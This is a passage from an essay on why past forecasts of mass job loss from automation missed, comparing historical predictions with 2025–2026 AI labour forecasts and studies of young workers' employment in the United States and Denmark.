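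The lower number isn't independent evidence. Arntz and her colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistakes in the 70 original labels carried over into their results. They also acknowledged that 9 per cent was an estimate of what machines could do, and that it was probably too high even for that.

Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, found a less reassuring reason for the gap. In the winter of 2017 they surveyed 35 experts, some from machine learning and some from Austrian companies, about Austria's 100 most common occupations. They asked whether algorithms or robots would take over each occupation's characteristic tasks to a significant degree within ten years. They analysed the answers in two ways.

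One version followed Frey and Osborne. It gave an occupation a 1 if at least three-quarters of the experts said yes and a 0 if at least three-quarters said no, then trained a model to tell the two groups apart. The other version followed Arntz and her colleagues and trained a model on the share of experts who said yes. For heavy truck drivers that share was 79 per cent, so the occupation was entered as 1 in the first version and 0.79 in the second.

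This seemingly small difference changes the whole distribution of scores. A model trained on ones and zeros pushes most workers towards either extreme, so many score above 70 per cent. A model trained on shares gathers them around the middle, so few score that high. Suppose a delivery driver's work is mostly like a truck driver's but includes more dealing with customers. The first model might give that driver 85 per cent and the second 65 per cent. Both scores suggest the job is fairly easy to automate, but only the first is above the 70 per cent threshold for high risk.

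Stephany and Lorenz concluded that the choice of model explains most of the difference between the high and low estimates, and that the attention to individual tasks explains little. Few readers of the headline percentages knew about this technical choice. The two researchers tested this on Austrian and German workers rather than on the original American data, and asked about tasks changing rather than whole jobs disappearing, so the result may not carry over exactly. But both their models ranked broad groups of occupations in much the same order, with clerks at the top and professionals near the bottom.

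### Truck drivers

In the 2010s, driving seemed the clearest case of work that computers could take over. Economists had used it in 2004 as an example of a task too complicated for computers, but within a decade Google's self-driving cars were on public roads. Frey and Osborne argued that detailed maps and better sensors had solved many of the engineering problems, and that algorithms might drive more safely than people because they never get distracted. They placed most transport workers in the first wave of automation.

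In 2017 the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, said driverless trucks could reduce the demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 per cent by 2030. In its most extreme scenario, 4.4 million of 6.4 million drivers would lose their jobs. The experts in Stephany and Lorenz's survey expected large changes by about the start of 2028.

Neither forecast's date has arrived, so neither has been proved wrong. But the number of American heavy truck drivers rose by more than a quarter in the ten years after Frey and Osborne wrote. Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, began regular deliveries without a driver only in 2025, on a motorway route in Texas. Drivers also secure loads, inspect brakes, deal with customers and back into awkward yards, so a truck that drives itself between cities could still need a person at each end.

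### Optimistic forecasts that missed

Optimists also made mistakes. The Conservative Political Centre's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979) said that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that Britain's real problem was moving people between jobs, since "we seem to have lost the ability to learn new skills". If that had been the main problem, employers would have gone on advertising jobs that nobody could fill. Instead, vacancies fell by more than half over the next two years while unemployment rose sharply.

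According to GAO, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected demand for typists to increase, though employers would prefer those who knew the new office machines. Instead, even typists who knew the machines lost work once managers began typing their own letters.

The Bureau's largest error was in manufacturing. In November 2001 its economists projected that the sector would add 577,000 jobs between 2000 and 2010, but it lost 5.8 million. They also expected total employment to grow by 22 million, but it was lower in 2010 than in 2000. The economists had not allowed for the surge in Chinese imports or the financial crisis. A forecast of factory job losses from automation would have been closer to the actual figure, though automation caused only part of the losses.

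Forecasters of the 2010s also overestimated how safe some jobs were. Frey and Osborne thought jobs requiring creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated for decades, and gave mathematicians' search for new principles as an example. Only 36 per cent of Stephany and Lorenz's experts thought machines would take over a significant part of software developers' tasks within ten years, less than half the share who expected this for truck drivers. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while nearly all trucks still had human drivers.

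## Why forecasts of mass job loss missed

People who forecast mass job loss kept making the same six mistakes. They expected machines to match human abilities too soon and employers to install new machines almost as soon as inventors had built them. They counted a task as a job, reported lost jobs without subtracting new ones, and left out work that nobody could yet name. Some also blamed machines for a recession. Many forecasts combined several of these mistakes, so it is hard to tell which one made a forecast wrong.

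### Abilities that arrived late

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, was a founder of artificial intelligence. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a 1957 talk he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon told his audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that they would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he added that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

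IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk. By then, the date by which Simon had predicted machines could do all human work had also passed, and robots still could not do jobs such as cleaning a hotel room.

Chess suits computers unusually well, because a programmer can describe every position exactly and the rules never change. Many of the first AI researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Taking an egg out of a refrigerator is much harder for a robot, which has to find the egg behind the milk and grip it without breaking it. Computers of Simon's day lacked the expectations that people bring to such a job. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) explains that people have a large stock of these expectations, some learned and some probably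 inborn, and so ignore most of what is logically possible but irrelevant.

Simon partly foresaw this. In the 1960 paper he wrote that "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" would be much harder to replace than the brain's problem-solving, which he expected machines to match within ten years. He was right about which would be harder, but ten years was far too short even for problem-solving.

Other early forecasters had to push back their dates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many predictions to their original sources. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would exist by 1978. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. After about 1973 few experts expected human-level machines in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems,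 programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

AI researchers have not always predicted that success was twenty years away. The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys (Grace 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 301 researchers when computers would have an even chance of doing most professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. Experts can also be too cautious. In programming, for example, machines have since advanced faster than most experts expected.

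A forecast is suspect when it is based on the assumption that a machine with one impressive ability is equally good at everything else. Better evidence would be a machine that does the messy parts of an ordinary job, in an ordinary workplace, without a person on hand to step in when it fails.

### Electric motors in factories

A machine that works can still take decades to spread. The economist Paul David used the electric motor to show why. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. In *Power in manufacturing*, Atack and Bateman estimate that electric motors accounted for 15,000 of the nearly 6 million horsepower in American factories in 1889. The other shares in the table come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and Devine (1983), *From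 Shafts to Wires*.

| Year | Share of factory machine power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each factory floor, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. Most of the first factory owners to buy large electric motors replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. This saved them little, because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs.

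The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. An engineer reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. But owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit, and the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that they did not want to scrap their existing equipment. They eventually switched because mains power became cheaper and labour more expensive, though one shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

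David coined "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, to describe enthusiasts who see a distant future clearly but not the obstacles on the way to it. He thought American computing in the late 1980s was at about the same stage as factory electrification around 1900. He also warned that matching figures could be a coincidence, and that the history of the electric motor could not be used to predict how quickly computing would develop.

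Industrial robots were slow to spread too. General Motors put the first one, the Unimate, to work in 1961, lifting red-hot door handles out of a die-casting machine, according to an essay on the automation debate in the magazine The American Interest. Other manufacturers had plenty of workers and were reluctant to buy a costly, unproven machine.

The date in a forecast may be when a machine will first work or when most employers will have bought one, and a reader judging a new forecast can check which. Many forecasters leave out estimates like Engelberger's calculation of what it would cost to replace workers with robots.

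### When machines take over part of a job

Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day, and drafting takes up 60 per cent of their time. A machine then does the drafting at almost no cost, so each translator can finish 25 pages a day. The number of translators needed depends on how many pages customers now want:

| Pages wanted per day | Translators needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (as before) | 40 |
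| 1,500 | 60 |
| 2,500 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 120 |

If machines take over a share *s* of the working time, sales must grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed. That factor is 1.25 for a fifth of the time, 2.5 for three-fifths and 10 for nine-tenths. If the price falls in line with labour costs, sales grow by this factor when the price elasticity of demand is exactly one.

The machine may also create tasks. If correcting its drafts takes a tenth of the translators' old working time, each finishes only 20 pages a day, and 2,000 pages a day are enough to keep all 100 employed. Licklider (1960) noted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that the human operators in some large computer systems mainly did what designers had found infeasible to automate. Such leftover work may require people with different training. Langlois gives the example of automatic telephone exchanges, which needed highly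 trained technicians and later programmers, whereas telephone operators had been trained for other work.

The 47 per cent estimate of 2013 shows how easily people confuse tasks with jobs. Frey and Osborne had labelled 37 of their 70 sample occupations as automatable. When Walsh surveyed people about the same 70, robotics researchers marked an average of 29 as at risk, AI researchers 31, and readers of a news website between 36 and 37. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so someone who thought machines could do 60 per cent of a job had to mark the whole job as at risk or not. The mistake is easiest to spot when somebody turns a percentage of tasks or hours into the same percentage of jobs without mentioning sales.

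### Uncounted new jobs

Seligman's calculation that America would run out of workers by 1999 subtracted lost jobs each year and added no new ones. Modern estimates often reach the public in much the same way, without the jobs expected to be gained. The American Interest lists a 2017 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, that machines might take over 23 per cent of American work by 2030, among studies that offer little comfort. But McKinsey expected new jobs and changes of occupation to reduce the effect greatly.

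Even if the 23 per cent of work consisted entirely of whole jobs, the loss would be just under 2 per cent of jobs a year. By Robinson's figures, between 2 and 3 per cent of American jobs disappeared each year in the mid-1960s, while total employment grew. Losses to machines might add to the usual ones, so 23 per cent could still do serious harm. But nobody can calculate the change in employment without also estimating how many jobs would be created.

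Forecasters struggle to estimate job creation because they can list today's occupations, such as bookkeeper and cashier, but not those of thirty years from now. Rifkin, for example, expected only a small knowledge elite to grow. According to The American Interest, McKinsey credits the personal computer with 16 million net new jobs over four decades, mostly outside the technology industry, in work such as financial analysis and call centres. That figure depends on a guess about what the economy would have been like without personal computers, but few people in 1980 would have predicted that computers would create jobs in call centres.

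Simon handled this difficulty better than most by predicting the kinds of work people would do. He expected them to move towards maintaining machines, designing products and organisations, and serving other people face to face. He added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". Langlois credits him with foreseeing the service economy.

Simon's example using particular occupations has proved less accurate. He supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. But bookkeeping clerks are still numerous, while stenographers have almost vanished from offices.

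A forecaster who lists job losses in detail but no gains has probably counted new work as zero. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they assume that gains will always match losses. Past rates offer a rough guide. By Autor and colleagues' direct count, new kinds of jobs have absorbed about 4 per cent of the American workforce per decade since 1970. If machines displaced people much faster than that, most of those displaced would need to find work in existing occupations.

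### Recessions and alarms

After the financial crisis of 2008, American unemployment stayed high for years, and even some cautious writers concluded that technology would keep it from ever falling much. By the end of the 2010s it had fallen to 3.6 per cent. The American Interest found the same pattern in the 1950s and 1960s, when writers worried about abundance in good years and lost jobs in bad ones. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* claims that fear of machines "reliably resurfaced when our economy faltered".

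The dates only partly support this. The table lists seven well-known American warnings alongside the unemployment rate. The 1928 rate comes from History News Network, and the rest are official annual averages. The average since 1948 is about 5.7 per cent.

| Year | Warning | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | *New York Times* report that machines were making "idle hands" | 4.2% |
| 1949 | Wiener's letter to Reuther | 5.9% |
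| 1964 | *The Triple Revolution* | 5.2% |
| 1982 | Debate over robots and the GAO study | 9.7% |
| 1995 | Rifkin's *The End of Work* | 5.6% |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne's estimate | 7.4% |
| 2018 | Andrew Yang's prediction that self-driving trucks would cause riots | 3.9% |

Only the warnings of 1982 and 2013 came when unemployment was well above average, and two came when it was low. The deep recession of the mid-1970s caused little alarm about automation. By 1975 that debate had lapsed, and Americans were worrying about pollution and scarce resources. Seven examples are too few for a statistical test, and a different list might show a different pattern. High unemployment seems to help a warning spread, and the alarm of the 1960s faded when jobs became plentiful, but people also raise the alarm when they see a striking new machine.

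The 1928 report had a stronger basis than the unemployment rate suggests. By Devine's figures, American factory output rose by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked in factories fell by 5 per cent. Factories were finally getting the full benefit of electric motors and needed less labour for each product.

Those figures also suggest how to tell job losses caused by machines from those caused by a recession. When machines replace workers, output holds steady or grows while hours fall. In a recession, output falls too, and even firms that have bought no new machines dismiss workers. This test works poorly just after a recession, the period the Ad Hoc Committee relied on.

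### Whether the forecasts were early or wrong

Forecasters who misjudged when machines would arrive can argue that they were merely early. This is a fair defence of Simon's chess prediction, which came true thirty years late, and of people who expected typists to disappear. But the defence needs a time limit, because otherwise a forecaster could keep moving the date to avoid being proved wrong.

Forecasts of mass job loss would probably have failed even with the right dates, because forecasters left out rising sales and new work. Electric motors had spread through most of American industry by 1929, yet factory hours had fallen by only 5 percent in ten years. When dial telephones replaced operators, young women mostly found other work.

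Simon badly misjudged machines but was right about total employment. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he argued that "economic institutions, not technology" determined how many people had jobs. He was replying to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed *The Triple Revolution*. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technical progress. He expected machines to be able to do any work, but thought people would keep the jobs in which their disadvantage was smallest.

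His success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the machines he expected did not arrive. If they had arrived by 1980, comparative advantage could have kept people employed, but at very low pay. The economic objections to the pessimists also depend on machines having limits. Those about counting tasks as jobs and leaving out new work hold only if people keep some of the tasks and get the new work. Confusing gross with net job losses is an error in any case, but the two figures would be close if machines also took all the new jobs.

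### Policy responses and remembered failures

Warnings can also turn out wrong because people act on them in time. President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the 1960s was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers, so worry about machines may have strengthened the case for the 1964 tax cut. But the cut came before the Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum, and the cut's best-known defenders were economists who blamed unemployment on weak spending. Reuther's union bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace people. Johnson's government adopted some of the training and regional aid that Reuther wanted.

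Governments did not adopt the pessimists' larger proposals. The United States never introduced a guaranteed income for everyone, and the British government elected in 1979 had no interest in Jenkins and Sherman's compulsory planning agreements. Even so, machines did not cause mass unemployment in either country. Policy probably reduced the harm from recessions and helped some displaced workers, but there is little sign that it averted a collapse in demand for labour.

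The failed warnings may have made later policy worse. The American Interest argues that automation began to seriously harm American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when the public had stopped paying attention. This is plausible for the pay and prospects of middle-wage workers, but it fits factory employment less well, because the number of factory jobs kept growing until 1979.

Lists of failed predictions make forecasters look more foolish than they were. The American Interest dates Simon's line about "any work" to 1956 and puts it next to Wiener's warning of mass unemployment, without mentioning that Simon expected people to keep their jobs. Such lists also often include a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found other errors in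 the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

He also warns that collections of AI forecasts are poor samples. In one collection of 65 individual forecasts, about 70 per cent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom a single interviewer had questioned. Most early AI papers did not predict a date, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish one. The job forecasts that people remember are a similarly poor sample. People still quote *The Collapse of Work*, the most pessimistic document in Zeman's ranking, but hardly anyone remembers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was right about printing compositors.

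Counting correct forecasts that have been forgotten would improve the forecasters' reputation more than it would support their claim about total employment. If machines had put a quarter of a country's workers out of a job, national statistics would show it even if the prediction had been forgotten. The forgotten successes are more likely to concern particular trades and industries. Since the 1960s, American manufacturing output has risen while the industry's share of jobs has shrunk, which is a little like what the Ad Hoc Committee expected of the whole economy, although imports caused many of the job losses.

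## Whether AI differs from earlier machines

Many people who doubt the current warnings argue that forecasts of mass job loss have always failed, so the forecasts about AI will fail too. The strength of this argument depends on why the earlier forecasts failed. If they failed because economies always create new work for people, the record is strong evidence against the new forecasts. It is much weaker evidence if the earlier machines were too limited, because AI may come to do most of the tasks people are paid for.

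### The argument from past failures

In May 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, cited the history of farming, electricity and the internet to argue that capitalist society is "very good at recreating jobs" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He admitted that this is little comfort to a town that loses its factory.

Sceptics can add that the alarming arguments have hardly changed. Theobald, Leontief and Rifkin each argued that computers were different from earlier machines, Leontief because they replaced thinking and not just muscle. Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) draws the same contrast between AI and all earlier machines. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) names speed and breadth as the two things that set AI apart. Theobald and Rifkin had said the same of computers.

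Forecasters copied one another, though, so the record of failed predictions contains perhaps only five separate waves of alarm, in the 1820s, the 1930s, the 1960s, around 1980 and in the 2010s. After *n* trials in which something never happened, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it happens next time at 1 / (*n* + 2). Five failures give a one in seven chance of mass unemployment, which few people would ignore. The figure is only an illustration, because the rule assumes that every trial is alike and that nobody knows anything else about the matter.

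The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the trials are alike. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories. The first is that an economy always creates enough work for people, and the second is that it does so only while people can still do many tasks better or more cheaply than machines. No earlier machine could do most tasks, so both theories imply that every past forecast of mass unemployment would fail. Two centuries of failed forecasts therefore leave the odds even.

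The record does discredit the forecasters' judgement. Wiener, Simon and Michael each thought that a machine able to do nearly any work was ten or twenty years away, and each was wrong. Anyone who now says that AI is such a machine, or soon will be, deserves the same suspicion. But people can test what AI can do directly instead of guessing from the history of power looms.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the opposing case in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that AI may replace human thinking more generally than any earlier technology, and may change the economy much faster. According to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a summary by the commentator saanyaojha, Amodei's January 2026 essay adds that the new jobs that would normally appear are mostly mental work, which AI is also well placed to do. The wage-cap argument and the models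 of full automation both depend on this premise about new tasks. If it is true, new jobs would not replace lost work as they usually have, but if it is false, AI may still resemble the electric motor.

### Forecasts since 2025

Amodei made his best-known forecast in an interview published by Axios on 28 May 2025. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The jobs could disappear without unemployment rising that far, because graduates who can't get office jobs may find other work.

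He repeated the warning that September, according to Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025). Earlier that summer, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had said AI would replace "literally half" of white-collar workers, without giving a date.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since then. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. On stage with Dimon in May, he brought up the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, Amodei said, people do the other 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. For everyone to keep a job, customers would have to buy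 ten times as much, as in the translators' arithmetic. Amodei added almost at once that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

In the June essay he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, which might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He gave no percentage or date, so nobody could ever show that this 2026 version was mistaken, whereas the 2025 forecast can still be checked at its deadline. Puri (2026) presented the warning again in late November, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Counting five years from that article gives a deadline of November 2031, eighteen months after the original one.

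Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, disagrees with him about the near term. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far, and that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Daron Acemoglu expects only a small effect on productivity even over ten years. According to Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, he forecasts that AI will add less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over that period, or under 0.7 per cent in all.

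Goldman Sachs economists take a position in between. In June 2026 they raised their estimate of the share of American jobs that AI could displace to just over 9 per cent. PYMNTS changed "could displace" to "will eliminate" in its headline, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), repeating a confusion of gross and net job losses that has accompanied such figures since the 1960s. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs argued in October that companies tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns. The McKinsey Global Institute expects 6 to 16 million Americans to need a new occupation by 2035.

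| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | half of entry-level office jobs gone, 10–20% unemployed | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Acemoglu | 2025 | under 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | ten years |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "decent possibility" of lasting job loss | none |
| McCrory | July 2026 | unemployment not noticeably higher because of AI | July 2027 |
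| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | up to 9% of workers displaced | "during the AI transition" |
| McKinsey | 2026 | 6 to 16 million workers change occupation | 2035 |

Amodei's forecast is much further from present conditions than the others. With 163.6 million Americans employed and 4 per cent of the labour force unemployed, a rate of 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more people out of work. Reaching that rate between December 2026 and May 2030 would take a net loss of about 250,000 jobs a month. Goldman put AI's net effect in mid-2026 at about 11,000 jobs lost a month. If that loss doubled every year, it would total less than 2 million jobs by May 2030, or about 10 million if it doubled every six months. The small effect today doesn't refute the forecast, but for it to come true, job losses would now have to grow very fast, in a way that no labour market has yet shown.

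### Shiller's warning

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, warned in June 2026 that frenzied fear of AI taking every job could become a self-fulfilling prophecy (Cirrone, 2026, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*). He didn't dismiss the fears, but he thought people should temper them. In his 2019 book *Narrative Economics*, he argued that talk of machines taking jobs had frightened people into spending less and had helped make the Depression worse.

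Fear of automation can itself eliminate jobs in at least two ways. If households save more because they expect to lose their jobs, sales fall and employers of all kinds cut back, so barbers lose work as well as programmers. If managers stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, the loss falls on the occupations people think AI threatens, even in firms that hardly use it. There is little sign of the first effect and some anecdotal evidence of the second. Axios reported in September 2025 that all twenty chief executives its journalists had spoken to privately the week before were lowering their hiring plans "at the dawn of AI". Some of those plans must have rested on what AI might do later, and such cuts leave graduates without jobs even if the managers turn out to be wrong.

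### What AI can do, and who uses it

Current AI models are far more general than any machine in the earlier debates. The same model can write software, translate a contract and summarise a medical record, though doing a whole job is harder. At the leading AI companies, such models write most of the code. Amodei writes in his June essay that four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line of it.

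Code is easier for AI than much other office work because a computer can test whether it runs. When answers can be checked, a model can try a problem repeatedly, and AI companies can train it on thousands of similar ones. A computer can't check in the same way whether the right findings were chosen for a report. Many jobs include both kinds of work, and the kind that is hard to check may account for a large share of the value even if it takes few of the hours.

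The success rate also matters. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch. If the AI succeeds half the time, the average task still takes five hours of human time, and sales would have to grow by 60 per cent to keep everyone busy. If it succeeds nine times in ten, human time falls to 1.8 hours, and sales would have to more than quadruple. A model that goes from succeeding half the time to nearly always succeeding could therefore threaten far more jobs than one that only moves on to longer tasks.

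McCrory attributes the lack of visible job losses to AI's unevenness. Claude does not do all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, and people with more expertise get better results from it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor calls AI a "normal technology", likewise expects more checking and supervision around a smaller core of tasks. Both points describe AI as it is now. Wiener could not have answered them in 1950, when computers could do almost nothing in an office, but someone who expects AI's gaps to close within a few years can.

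Employers are still adopting AI. A quarter of American business establishments use it, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing, and 28.2 per cent of all establishments expect to use AI within six months. The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so the figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. The figure also counts a bakery whose owner drafts letters with a chatbot the same as an insurer that settles claims with one.

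Electric motors took about 25 years to supply a quarter of the power in American factories, whereas ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. The comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because the motors' share of factory horsepower measures how much work they did, while the Census figure measures only whether anyone uses AI at all. Managers may also be slow to replace staff with AI. The political writer Richard Hanania listed reasons a middle manager might keep staff whom AI could replace, including having "someone to share blame with if things go wrong".

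### Young workers in the United States

The most discussed evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which handles the pay of roughly one in six American workers. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

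Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* in August 2026 with data up to June. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19 per cent relative to the rest, a gap that had been 15 per cent a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

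The 19 per cent figure measures how far young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind others of their age. Their employment actually fell by 11 per cent in more than three and a half years, far less than a loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

Some details fit AI rather well. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge that can be written in a textbook, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge people pick up by practice. A model trained on text should be better at the first kind of knowledge than the second.

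Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version came out. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others blamed excessive hiring by technology firms, remote work or distortions left over from the pandemic. The interest-rate explanation is reasonable because the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply from March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared, and young technology firms that depend on investors' money cut hiring first.

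Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested several of these ideas. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for how sensitive each worker's industry was to interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022 exposed young workers were back to about where they had been before the pandemic, so their later losses weren't just the end of a boom.

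The three researchers list other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they compare young people with the same education, which might mean that demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI. But graduates hold most of the exposed jobs, so adjusting for education could also remove part of a real effect of AI. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys, and the results became more sensitive to statistical choices when the researchers allowed for each firm's overall hiring. They call the patterns descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

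However, other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

### Denmark

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues know which occupations AI could affect but not which employers use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard observed both by working with Denmark's statistical office to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared people who had started using chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

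Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the margin of error excludes average effects above 2 per cent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people, dismiss more or change the ages of the people they hired.

They found that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark as well, but no more in firms that had adopted chatbots than in firms that hadn't. This suggests some other cause, and of their findings it is the hardest to reconcile with the Stanford team's.

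The AI explanation could still be right, because a comparison between firms that adopted chatbots and firms that did not would miss any effects AI had on both. Managers in firms without chatbots may have held back from hiring because they expected to use AI soon, as Shiller's warning would suggest. Customers may also use AI themselves instead of paying for a service, and an agency that has never used a chatbot would then lose as much business as one that has.

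The Danish records end in December 2024, when most users had a chatbot that answered questions, not an agent that could work alone for hours. The first version of *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) reported an average time saving of 3 per cent. Even if every employer had cut jobs in proportion, the study could barely have detected the loss. The result is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't establish what effect the agents of 2026 have.

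Inside the firms, about 8 per cent of chatbot users had entirely new tasks because of AI, and about 17 per cent did where the employer promoted it. They drafted material with AI, checked its output or fitted it into the firm's routines. People who adopted chatbots were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of adopters who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. This may be because more ambitious workers were the first to try the new tools.

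### The whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale University takes a broader view by measuring how fast the mix of occupations is changing. Its researchers reason that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, a smaller share of them would work in the jobs it can do. Their summary for Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes a labour market that was mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduces the lab's main findings from October 2025, which were that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, that the change had begun before AI was widespread, and that exposure to AI had no visible link to employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that an update around the middle of 2026 came to much the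 same conclusion.

This is mostly compatible with the Stanford result. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 of every 100 workers in an occupation, and their number falls 19 per cent short, the occupation is short of about 1.5 workers in 100. That would hardly change a measure of the whole occupational mix. McCrory found no worsening in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often does, but unemployment figures would hardly reflect the shortfall either. American statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job does not count as an unemployed programmer.

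| Researchers | What they compared | Data to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% gap in employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | users and non-users of chatbots in exposed occupations | December 2024 | effects above 2% ruled out |
| Yale Budget Lab | the mix of all occupations over time | mid-2026 | no link with exposure |
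| McCrory | unemployment in more and less exposed jobs | mid-2026 | no relative worsening |

Only the American and Danish studies conflict, over what caused the decline among the young. The other two results are compatible with a loss limited to people starting their careers. German manufacturers also reduced their workforces this way when they installed robots.

### Layoffs and Goldman's estimates

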